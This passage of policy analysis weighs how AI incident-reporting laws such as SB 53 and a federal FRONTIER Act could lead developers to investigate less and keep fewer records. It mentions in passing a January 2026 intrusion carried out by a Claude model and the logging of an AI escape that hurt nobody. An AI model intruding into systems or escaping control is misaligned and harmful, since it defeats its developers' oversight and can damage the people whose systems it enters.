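Reporting duties may also give developers a reason to know less about their own systems. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't investigate a strange log entry may never trigger it. Employees may stop writing down doubts if an email could later prove that the company knew its statement was misleading. The exemption for good-faith statements adds to this incentive, because good faith is easier to claim when the company's files contain no warnings.

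Developers can also protect themselves through their safety frameworks. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a vague promise is safer for it than a precise one. It is allowed to weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The federal FRONTIER Act's broader definition of an incident would bring more near misses to a regulator's attention, but it would also make each one more troublesome for developers to record. Logging an escape that hurt nobody could trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline, while under SB 53 a developer can often log the same event without having to report it.

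Developers have reasons to keep good records. Engineers need logs to find out why a model misbehaved, and records can help an honest company show that a statement was reasonable at the time. A law could strengthen these incentives by requiring the kind of automatic test log described earlier and treating missing entries as evidence against the developer. SB 53's five-year rule does much less, because it applies only to information that a developer redacts from published documents.

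There is some evidence that a mild reporting duty doesn't stop developers from keeping records. SB 53 was already in force when a Claude model carried out the January 2026 intrusion, and Anthropic still had the records in August. But that is one company under a law with small fines, and a developer facing a fine of 600 million might keep fewer logs.
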